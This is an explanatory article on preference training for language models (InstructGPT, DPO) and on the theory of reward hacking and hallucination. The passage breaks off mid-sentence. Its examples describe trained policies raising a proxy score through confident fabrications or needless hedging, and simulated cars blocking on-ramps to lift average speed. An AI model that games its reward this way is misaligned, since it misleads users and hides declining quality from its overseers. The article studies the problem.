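# Reward hacking, hallucination and toxicity in language models trained on human preferences

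## How preference training works and why it was expected to curb falsehood and toxicity

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, much of it from the internet, until it predicts the next word well. Web pages contain myths, errors and insults, so a program that continues them well will sometimes produce these too. Preference training is a later and much cheaper stage that is meant to correct this. People compare two or more answers to the same prompt and pick the best, and developers then tune the model towards the sort of answer people pick.

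Developers hoped that preference training would reduce hallucination and toxicity. A hallucination is a plausible statement that is false or, when the model works from a given text, unsupported by that text. Toxicity is rude, hateful, threatening or sexually explicit language. But the training usually maximizes a score from a second network that has learned to predict people's choices, and some worse answers earn high scores. Researchers call exploiting this gap between score and quality "reward hacking". Depending on what the score rewards, preference training might reduce hallucination and toxicity, leave them unchanged, or increase them.

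### The pipeline in InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, a model that only continues text, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, called labelers, after a screening test that checked, among other things, how well candidates spotted sensitive text.

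Labelers first wrote the answers they would want to see for about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The labelers then judged answers instead of writing them. The usual reason for this switch, which Lambert gives in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one.

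For each of some 33,000 further prompts, a labeler ranked between four and nine answers from the model. A ranking of four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36. These comparisons train the reward model, a language model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights) whose last layer has been replaced so that it outputs a single number for a whole answer instead of probabilities for the next word.

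Nobody tells the reward model what number an answer deserves. The data only show which of two answers a person ranked higher, and the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, uses nothing else:

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\; E_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer that won the comparison, and $y_l$ is the one that lost. $D$ is the collection of comparisons, and $E$ is the average over it. The reward model's score for answer $y$ is $r_\theta(x,y)$, where $\theta$ are the weights that training adjusts. $K$ is the number of answers in the ranking, and $\binom{K}{2}$ is the number of pairs among them. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, which can be read as a probability.

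If the scores of two answers differ by 1, the reward model predicts a 73% chance that a labeler prefers the higher-scoring one, since $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73. A gap of 0 means even odds, and a gap of 3 means about 95%. A gap of 1 adds about 0.31 to the loss if the labeler preferred the higher-scoring answer, and about 1.31 if the labeler preferred the other one. So training widens the gaps that agree with the labelers and shrinks or reverses the ones that don't.

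The loss in this formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves it unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set the zero point themselves, at the average score of the labelers' own written answers. This also matters for truth because, as Lambert stresses, the chosen answer in a comparison is only better than the alternatives shown, and all of them may be wrong. If four answers to a history question all give a wrong date, ranking them still produces six pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and none of the pairs records that the date was wrong.

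The last step is reinforcement learning, that is, learning by trial and reward. The model in training, now called the policy, receives a prompt and writes an answer; the reward model scores it; and an algorithm named PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No human looks at these answers. The policy's training maximizes this objective:

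$$J(\phi) = E_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\phi}\Big[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big] + \gamma\, E_{t\sim P}\big[\log \pi_\phi(t)\big]$$

$J(\phi)$ is the objective, $\phi$ is the policy's weights, and $\pi_\phi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under the starting model, a frozen copy of the model produced by supervised fine-tuning. The first average is taken over prompts and the policy's own answers to them. The quantity averaged is the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The logarithm measures how much more likely an answer is under the policy than under the starting model, and its average over the policy's answers is the KL distance, measured in nats. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty per nat, which was 0.02 in InstructGPT.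 An answer that has become about 150 times more likely (roughly 5 nats) therefore loses only 0.1 points of reward.

The final term rewards the policy for still predicting the ordinary text from GPT-3's original training well. $P$ is that text, $t$ is a passage from it, and $\gamma$, the term's weight, is 27.8. Without this term, tuning lowered the models' scores on several public tests of reading and translation.

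The KL penalty discourages the model from drifting away from the supervised model it started as. It is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgment. Most of the comparisons used to train the reward model came from supervised models, so its scores are best supported for similar answers. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising while real quality falls. In their tests, human ratings were poor when the penalty coefficient $\beta$ was 0 or 2, and best when it was around 0.01 to 0.02.

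The method worked very well by the standard it optimizes, human preference. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons, and the reinforcement learning run took about one-sixtieth of the computing used for GPT-3's original training. Early tests for invented details and toxic text were also encouraging, though less consistently. Many newer projects replace some or all of the human judgments with judgments from AI models, and Lambert notes that the mix used for the latest models is not public.

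### Best-of-n and DPO

Developers can also use a reward model without reinforcement learning. In best-of-n, they sample $n$ answers to a prompt, score each one and keep the top one. The model's weights never change, but a larger $n$ still selects more strongly for high scores.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, goes the other way and drops the separate reward model. *Foundations of Large Language Models*, a 2025 textbook, gives a motive: *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that reliable reward models are hard to train and that a poor one can do real damage to the policy. The method, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced, rests on a piece of algebra. Leave out the $\gamma$ term, and the objective above has an exact solution, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) writes as

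$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\right)$$

In words, the best policy $\pi^*$ takes the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Now put this expression into the pairwise loss. Both answers in a pair share the same prompt, so the awkward $Z(x)$ cancels, and what remains involves only the policy $\pi_\theta$ (with $\theta$ now standing for the policy's weights) and the starting model:

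$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -E_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model. The log ratios between the trained and starting models' probabilities serve as the reward. DPO learns from the same kind of comparisons as methods with a separate reward model, so it also fails to penalize falsehoods that raters overlook. *Direct Preference Optimization* left open how overoptimization would show up without a separate reward model.

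### What counts as reward hacking, hallucination and toxicity

The score that training maximizes is the proxy reward, and the quality it stands for is the true reward. Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward in ways that lower true reward. It requires no intention, because training makes high-scoring behavior more common whatever the reason for the high score. In a harmless example, a user asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. The pumpkin would most likely explode, but InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome and listed factors and possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their own instructions were the cause. They had told labelers to reward modesty about what one knows, so labelers may have favored answers that hedge, and the reward model may have learned to do the same.

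How hallucination can be checked depends on the task. In a closed task, such as summarizing an article, the model should use only the text it receives, so a labeler can compare its output with that text. An open question has no such text, so someone has to know the answer or look it up. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers mark whether each closed-task output contained a hallucination, and they tested open questions with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. They did not claim to measure honesty, because that would require comparing what a model writes with what it "believes", and nobody could determine its beliefs from the network.

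A model can also avoid a false statement by abstaining, which means declining to answer or admitting that it doesn't know. Whether it should abstain depends on its calibration, the match between the confidence it expresses and how often it is right. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) includes calibration in its definition of honesty, so an assistant should be right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence.

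Most studies measure toxicity with a classifier, usually Perspective, a publicly available service that scores a passage from 0 to 1, with higher scores for text that readers are more likely to find toxic. The prompts usually come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of nearly 100,000 sentence openings, some toxic and some innocuous, which Gehman and colleagues published in 2020. The model continues each opening, commonly 25 times, and the classifier scores each continuation. Researchers then report the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over prompts, or how often a score passes 0.5.

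These toxicity scores are not fully reliable. The classifiers learn from human labels, and Askell and colleagues list as known faults low agreement among the people who label toxicity and biased labels for text about certain minorities. Some of their models also finished the sentence and then wrote an imaginary user's reply, typically a cheerful thank-you. These replies lowered the toxicity score more than the safety measures being tested did, so the researchers had to block them. Absolute scores also cannot be compared between papers, because Ouyang and colleagues drew their prompts evenly across levels of toxicity, which gave toxic prompts more weight than standard sampling does and raised their scores.

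### The expectation and its four assumptions

The hope that training on preferences would fix both falsehood and toxicity goes back largely to Askell and colleagues, whose goal was an assistant that is helpful, honest and harmless. Honest meant accurate, calibrated and open about its own limits, while harmless included being neither offensive nor discriminatory. Making models larger would not achieve this on its own, since the toxicity of their untuned models rose steadily with size. Anthropic, where they worked, soon turned the criteria into instructions for raters. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers chose the more helpful and honest of two replies, or tried to provoke harmful and toxic ones, and the resulting preference scores served as the reward.

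Askell and colleagues reasoned that a model that cannot learn to recognize good outcomes will struggle to produce them, so large gains in recognition suggested that large gains in behavior might follow. This was a forecast, as they ran no reinforcement learning in that paper. Learning from pairs clearly beat imitation where quality comes in degrees, as with summaries, but made little difference where an answer simply passes or fails, as with computer code. Their imitation models were already strong on code, which may explain part of this. Whether a stated date is correct looks more like pass or fail, so their results gave better grounds for expecting well-made answers than true ones.

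The expectation that preference training would curb falsehood and toxicity rests on four assumptions: raters notice both problems, the reward model learns what they noticed, maximizing its score reduces actual falsehood and toxicity, and the improvement carries over to new prompts.

Raters can easily notice an insult, but they may need to search to catch a wrong date, and they work under time pressure. Askell and colleagues had crowdworkers in the United States choose the more helpful and honest of two replies in about 6,000 comparisons. Ratings rose steadily with model size from 197 million to 13 billion parameters, but barely changed between 13 billion and 52 billion. The researchers blamed sparse instructions and an incentive to finish quickly, rather than concluding that the two largest models were equally good.

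The reward model also learns such judgments imperfectly. Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four of the groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the held-out labelers' choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for labelers whose judgments were in the training data. (An appendix to the paper swaps the two figures.) Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Part of the error reflects disagreement among the labelers themselves, since any two of them agreed only about 73% of the time.

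A ranking also leaves out some of what the labeler noticed, because it records only one overall verdict. While collecting training data, Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation they reversed the order, saying that truthfulness and harmlessness were what they really cared about. A labeler following the training instructions could therefore notice an error in a useful answer and still rank it first. This meant that the proxy reward differed from the true reward by design, before any optimization began. The researchers chose this order because putting truth and safety first would have meant training the model to refuse some requests, with a risk that it would refuse innocent ones too, and they left that to later work.

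Reward hacking arises from maximizing the score, and a small version of the problem appeared before anyone tuned InstructGPT. Askell and colleagues sampled 100 attempts at each of many programming tasks, had a preference model choose the best of $k$ attempts, and tested whether the chosen code was correct. For some of their models, the chance that the top-scoring attempt was correct did not rise consistently with $k$, although having more attempts to choose from should help or at least do no harm. They called this a failure of robustness.

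InstructGPT's responses to unfamiliar kinds of prompts gave reasons for optimism. It followed instructions in French and answered questions about code, though both were rare in its training data. It did less well with questions built on a false premise. When a user asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the largest model gave several theories, attributed some to unnamed experts, and then added that no hard evidence supported any of them. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the training prompts contained too few false premises for the model to learn to reject them.

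## Theory: why maximizing a learned score can lower real quality

Askell and colleagues used a preference model to pick the best of many attempts at a program, and found that more attempts did not always raise the chance that the chosen code worked. The theory of reward hacking explains how this can happen, and how the same process can lead a language model to invent more facts than it did before training. Much of the theory elaborates Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

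In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. In regressional Goodhart, selecting for high scores also selects for errors that happen to raise the score. In extremal Goodhart, score and quality are correlated in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones. In causal Goodhart, someone raises the score by changing something that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it, as when a student adds references to a weak essay because good essays tend to have them. In adversarial Goodhart, someone with other goals deliberately exploits the measure.

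### Hackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ for the average proxy reward and average true reward of a policy $\pi$. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

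Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the score and lowers the quality. If the set contains no such pair of policies, the rewards are unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the proxy gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom and ignores the kitchen, no change in which rooms the robot cleans can raise the proxy score while lowering the true reward. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 and is worth 2.

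Skalse and colleagues proved that an imperfect but unhackable proxy always exists for a finite set of policies, such as robots that make fixed choices of rooms. A language model instead spreads probability over answers, and those probabilities can vary continuously. Over the set of all such policies, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the true reward does or give every policy the same value. The paper's abstract mentions only the second case, but the theorem includes both. The result still holds when we consider only policies that already do well on the proxy.

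A small invented example shows why the condition is so strict. Three answers have true quality 10, 5 and 0, and the proxy scores them 10, 9 and 0, so it ranks them correctly. One policy always gives the middle answer, while another gives the best answer 60% of the time and the worst 40%. The second policy has higher average quality (6 against 5) but a lower average proxy score (6 against 9), so the proxy is hackable. Yet a policy that fully maximizes the proxy will always give the best answer, which is what its developers want.

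The theorem shows that a harmful change from one possible policy to another exists, but it doesn't show that training will produce that change. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict. They advise developers to treat a learned reward as a way of producing a policy, and to validate that policy separately before releasing it.

### Where the KL penalty leads

To find out where training actually heads, one has to look at the objective. For a single prompt, and without the term that rewards predicting ordinary text, the KL-penalized objective is

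$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

The reward $r(y)$ equals $\beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, so it can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

Now let $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and $\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$. Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities in $\pi^*$ add up to 1, and the objective becomes

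$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ is the KL distance of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy. A KL distance is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy. This is the solution that DPO builds on. Statisticians call the operation exponential tilting, and Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, describes preference training in the same terms.

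If one answer scores 0.4 points higher than another, tilting multiplies its odds relative to the other by $e^{0.4/\beta}$, which is about 2 when $\beta$ is 0.6 and about 55 when $\beta$ is 0.1. An answer that was rare before tilting can become the most likely one if its score is high enough.

In an invented example, a model can give three answers to a question. An honest answer has true quality 0.9 and proxy reward 0.6. A vague one has quality 0.6 and reward 0.4. A confident fabrication has quality 0.1, but the reward model scores it 1.0 because of its assured tone. The starting model gives the honest answer and the vague answer 49% of the time each and fabricates 2% of the time. A smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty and therefore stronger optimization.

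| Penalty $\beta$ | Honest | Vague | Fabrication | Mean proxy reward | Mean true quality | KL distance (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.51 | 0.737 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 56% | 40% | 4% | 0.54 | 0.745 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 22% | 18% | 0.63 | 0.689 | 0.34 |
| 0.1 | 30% | 4% | 66% | 0.86 | 0.358 | 2.07 |

Light optimization helps a little because it mainly replaces vague answers with honest ones. Stronger optimization mostly increases fabrication. The proxy reward rises with each row of the table, so a developer who watched only that number would think the model was steadily improving.

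The turning point follows from a short calculation. Let $\lambda = 1/\beta$, so that a larger $\lambda$ means stronger optimization, and write $q(y)$ for true quality. Differentiating the mean true quality of the tilted policy gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}E_\lambda[q] = \text{Cov}_\lambda(q, r)$$

Quality therefore improves while true quality and proxy reward have a positive covariance among the current policy's answers, and declines once the covariance turns negative, which happens near $\beta = 0.6$ in the example. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) derives a corresponding condition for a softened form of best-of-n, which draws several answers and picks one at random with odds that favor high scores.

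In the example, ordinary best-of-n similarly raises mean true quality at first and then lowers it as $n$ grows. It returns a fabrication whenever at least one of the $n$ samples is one, which happens with probability $1 - 0.98^n$. Mean true quality rises to about 0.82 at $n = 4$, since four samples usually include an honest answer and rarely a fabrication. At $n = 50$, best-of-n returns a fabrication 64% of the time, and mean true quality falls to 0.39.

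### Selection on noise

The example assumes that the reward model overrates one particular kind of bad answer. Random scoring errors have a milder effect. Suppose that the proxy reward is $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true quality, $X$ is an error unrelated to it, and both follow bell curves with mean zero. Among answers that score $u$, average true quality is

$$E[V \mid U = u] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_X^2}\,u$$

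where $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_X^2$ are the variances of quality and error. If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. This is regressional Goodhart. Khalaf and colleagues compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

The fraction in the formula is always positive, so higher scores still mean better answers on average. Harder selection therefore keeps improving quality, though by less than the scores suggest. Tilting leads to the same conclusion. Because $e^{(V+X)/\beta}$ equals $e^{V/\beta}\cdot e^{X/\beta}$, tilting acts on quality and error separately, and quality has the same distribution as it would under a perfect reward model with the same $\beta$. But the noise moves the policy further from the starting model than necessary, and the extra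 KL distance increases error without improving quality.

This kind of noise can't explain a fall in quality, so a developer who sees one should look for a different flaw in the reward model.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Maximizing a learned score can lower real quality when the score's errors are occasionally enormous. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential (formally, if $e^{tx}\,P(X > x)$ grows without limit as $x$ increases, for every $t > 0$). *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting model, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high mean proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL distance from that model. A KL penalty therefore offers little protection against such errors.

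To build such a policy, choose a high score $t$ and raise the total probability of all answers above it to $c/t$. Each of those answers scores more than $t$, so they add at least about $c$ to the mean. As an invented example, suppose the chance of scoring above $t$ is originally $1/t^3$ and $c$ is 10. For $t = 1{,}000$, the policy gives these answers 1% of the time, at a KL distance of about 0.15 nats. For $t = 100{,}000$, it gives them 0.01% of the time, and the distance is only about 0.002 nats. If the original chance were $e^{-t}$ instead, which is a light tail, the distance would stay at about 10 nats for both values of $t$.

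A policy like this answers almost every prompt as the starting model would, so its true quality hardly changes while its proxy reward rises sharply. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. But they also proved that if quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then true quality under the best policy grows without bound as the penalty weakens.

Heavy-tailed errors also undermine simple selection, where a developer keeps only answers that score above a threshold. If the errors are independent of quality and have much heavier tails, raising the threshold eventually returns average quality to its level before selection, because nearly all the remaining answers passed due to huge errors. Average quality doesn't fall below that level, because with independent errors a better answer is always at least as likely to pass as a worse one.

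Kwa and colleagues then tested whether reward models have heavy-tailed scores. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two open reward models, and used the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked close to a bell curve, and the one doubtful case, Starling on random text, was compatible with a light tail. They also ran an automated search for text that Starling overrates. The best example scored about 2.2, against a typical score of 0.3, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02 points, at a KL distance of about 13 nats. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too. Still, heavy tails don't look like the main problem with these two models.

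### When the correlation breaks

If a reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of real quality, maximizing its score should not lower that quality. Yet Gao and colleagues measured drops in quality with small reward models, and Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are not independent.

In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the reward model's errors depend on quality in a way that is easy to miss. True quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad answers perfectly, but it adds a random error, drawn from a wider bell curve, to the scores of middling answers, those within 1 of the average. The errors average out to zero at every level of quality, so the reward model looks unbiased. But the highest scores go almost entirely to middling answers with large positive errors.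 As selection gets stricter, mean quality therefore levels off at 1, the top of the middling range, because the better middling answers need a smaller error to reach a very high score. Kwa and colleagues incorrectly give this limit as 0. If the errors were independent of quality, mean quality would keep growing. It falls below its starting level only if the errors favor worse answers, as they do for the confident fabrication.

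*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking in terms of this kind of breakdown. The paper calls a reward a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the behavior of some base policy, which for a language model would usually be the model after supervised fine-tuning. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. The definition fits ordinary usage better, because it excludes proxies that never correlated positively with the true reward and requires the true reward to fall below the base policy's level.

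A simple example comes from a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars share the road with human drivers. The goal is to shorten total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. In normal traffic, a higher average speed usually means shorter commutes. But autonomous cars trained to maximize average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the failure could not be predicted from the correlation in normal traffic.

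The three-answer example follows the same pattern. The correlation between true quality and proxy reward is about +0.39 under the starting model and about −0.67 at $\beta = 0.2$. When $\beta$ is below about 0.32, mean quality is lower than its starting value of 0.737, and the policy is reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it.

They also proved a limit on the damage. Let $\rho$ be the correlation under the base policy, $\sigma_{\text{true}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{proxy}}$ the standard deviations of the two rewards there, and $\Delta J$ the change in mean reward from the base policy to the optimized one. Then

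$$\frac{\Delta J_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\Delta J_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) is another measure of distance from the base policy. It is the average of $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{base}}(y) - 1$ over the optimized policy's answers. If the gain in proxy reward is larger than the distance term, true reward must have risen. In the three-answer example at $\beta = 0.6$, the formula guarantees a gain in quality of at least 0.006, and the actual gain is 0.008. At $\beta = 0.2$, it only rules out losses greater than 0.060, and the actual loss is 0.048.

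The result suggests penalizing chi-squared distance instead of KL distance. At $\beta = 0.1$ the fabrication is 33 times as likely as at the start. KL distance uses the logarithm of that ratio, about 3.5, while chi-squared distance uses the ratio itself. Laidlaw and colleagues tried both penalties on a language model, using a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The starting model's true reward was 16.4. Training without a penalty lowered it to 9.2, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.8 and the best chi-squared penalty to 16.9. The difference between the two penalties was smaller than the variation between repeated runs with the KL penalty.

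### Applying the theorems to an actual model

An imperfect proxy can be safe to maximize. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a reward model that adds the same constant to every score is wrong about every answer but still ranks them all correctly, so the error has no effect on optimization. The covariance formula supports the broader claim that if a reward model ranks all the answers to a prompt correctly, the covariance can't be negative and stronger optimization never lowers mean quality, no matter how distorted the sizes of the scores are.

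Khalaf and colleagues describe four curves that true quality can follow as optimization gets stronger. It can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. A fifth shape is also possible, although they claim to prove that there are no others. It appears if the three-answer example gains an excellent, well-sourced answer with quality 1.0 and proxy reward 1.2, which the starting model gives once in 100 million times. Mean quality then rises slightly, falls to about 0.1 as fabrications take over, and climbs back almost to 1 by $\beta = 0.01$, when the excellent answer has displaced the others.

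Whether maximizing a learned score lowers real quality depends on which answers the reward model overrates, how likely those answers were at the start of training, and how far training goes. The theorems therefore don't support the claim in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), that reward hacking is an inevitable consequence of reducing complex human goals to a simple score. That reduction does lose information, since a valid proof and a made-up one may earn the same score.

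None of this is easy to measure for a real model. In the three-answer example, a developer might check the reward model on 30 answers from the starting model. There is a 55% chance that none of them would be a fabrication, and in that case score and quality would be perfectly correlated across the honest and vague answers. Checking high-scoring answers from the tuned model would reveal the problem much sooner.

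Distance from the starting model is also an unreliable guide to whether the scores are still accurate. Wahi notes that a model may change a lot and still produce outputs that are scored accurately, or change only slightly and exploit an error in the scores.

The formula for $\pi^*$ also describes an endpoint that training may never reach. InstructGPT's penalty coefficient was 0.02, and at that setting a one-point advantage in reward would multiply an answer's odds by $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$. Training that stops after a limited number of steps almost certainly ends far short of this, so the outcome depends on which high-scoring answers the policy finds during training.

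For hallucination, the most important unknown is how the reward model scores a fabrication compared with an honest answer. If the fabrication in the example scores 0.5 instead of 1.0, then at $\beta = 0.1$ fabrications make up 1.3% of answers instead of 66%. That is below the 2% at the start, and mean quality rises to 0.85. Similarly, if the reward model scores an insult half a point below a civil answer, the insult's odds relative to that answer fall by a factor of about 150 at the same $\beta$.

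## Theory: why training and grading reward made-up answers

The three-answer example assumed a starting model that gave a fabricated answer 2% of the time, and optimization made that answer its most common one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains where such fabrications come from and why they survive later training. A model lacks many facts because its training text mentions them rarely or never, and the tests that developers use to compare models give more credit for guessing than for admitting ignorance.

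Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a revised version in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). The new title emphasizes testing, and the revision keeps the main theorems and adds an experiment on four commercial models. Kalai and colleagues disclose that three of the four authors are current or former OpenAI employees.

### Generating valid text is harder than recognizing it

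The first half of the theory concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. False statements in that text are an obvious source of hallucination, so Kalai and colleagues assume there are none and show that the model still makes errors.

Suppose someone builds a test of telling valid text from errors. Half the test items come from the training distribution, and so are valid, and the other half are plausible errors picked at random. A language model can take this test without further training. If there are $|E|$ possible errors, count a text as valid when the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, and as an error otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

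$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of test items the model misclassifies ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). $|V|$ is the number of valid texts, usually far smaller than $|E|$. The last term, $\delta$, is the difference between the share of the training distribution that lies above the threshold and the share of the model's output that does.

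The proof considers the two ways a model can fail the test. If the model classifies an error as valid, it gives that error a probability above $1/|E|$. The error makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, so the model produces it more than twice as often as the test contains it. If the model classifies valid text as an error, it gives that text a probability of at most $1/|E|$. When $\delta$ is small, the model produces about as much low-probability text as the training distribution contains. Valid texts can contribute at most $|V|/|E|$ to the total probability of this output, so the rest must be errors.

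Birthday questions illustrate the bound. For question answering, the ratio $|V|/|E|$ is the number of valid answers to a question divided by the number of wrong ones. A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". Suppose the training text always answers with a date, and 30% of the questions concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. For those people, it can only give each date a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model misclassifies their correct birthdays as wrong, and these make up 15% of the test. Doubling 15% and subtracting 2/364 gives a lower bound of about 29.4%. The model's actual error rate is 29.9%.

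The model could avoid all these errors by answering "I don't know" to that 30%. But then all of its output would lie above the threshold, compared with 70% of the training distribution, so $\delta$ would be 0.30 and the bound would guarantee nothing. Pretraining discourages this, because, as Kalai and colleagues show, a model with nonzero $\delta$ can lower its training loss by rescaling the probabilities of all texts above the threshold. A well-trained model should therefore have a small $\delta$.

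They call a small $\delta$ a weak form of calibration. This kind of calibration concerns the probabilities a model gives to texts, not the confidence it expresses to users. A model that abstains whenever it doesn't know can be perfectly calibrated in what it tells users and still have a large $\delta$.

Lauren Leffer in *Scientific American* in 2024 and Nicola Jones in *Nature* in 2025 claimed that hallucination can never be eliminated. Kalai and colleagues reply that it is inevitable only for models fresh from pretraining. A program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise answers "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Such a program would be of little use, so the example shows that hallucination is avoidable in principle, but not how often a useful assistant would have to abstain.

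### Facts that appear only once

Alan Turing's method for estimating how much is missing from a sample can be applied to the birthdays in a training set. It uses the items that appear exactly once. For example, if a birdwatcher's last 100 sightings include 20 species seen only once, there is about a 20% chance that the next bird belongs to a species not among those sightings.

Kalai and colleagues apply this to facts that follow no pattern. Let $N$ be the number of training examples, and let $\text{sr}$, the singleton rate, be the number of questions answered exactly once, divided by $N$. With a probability of at least 99%,

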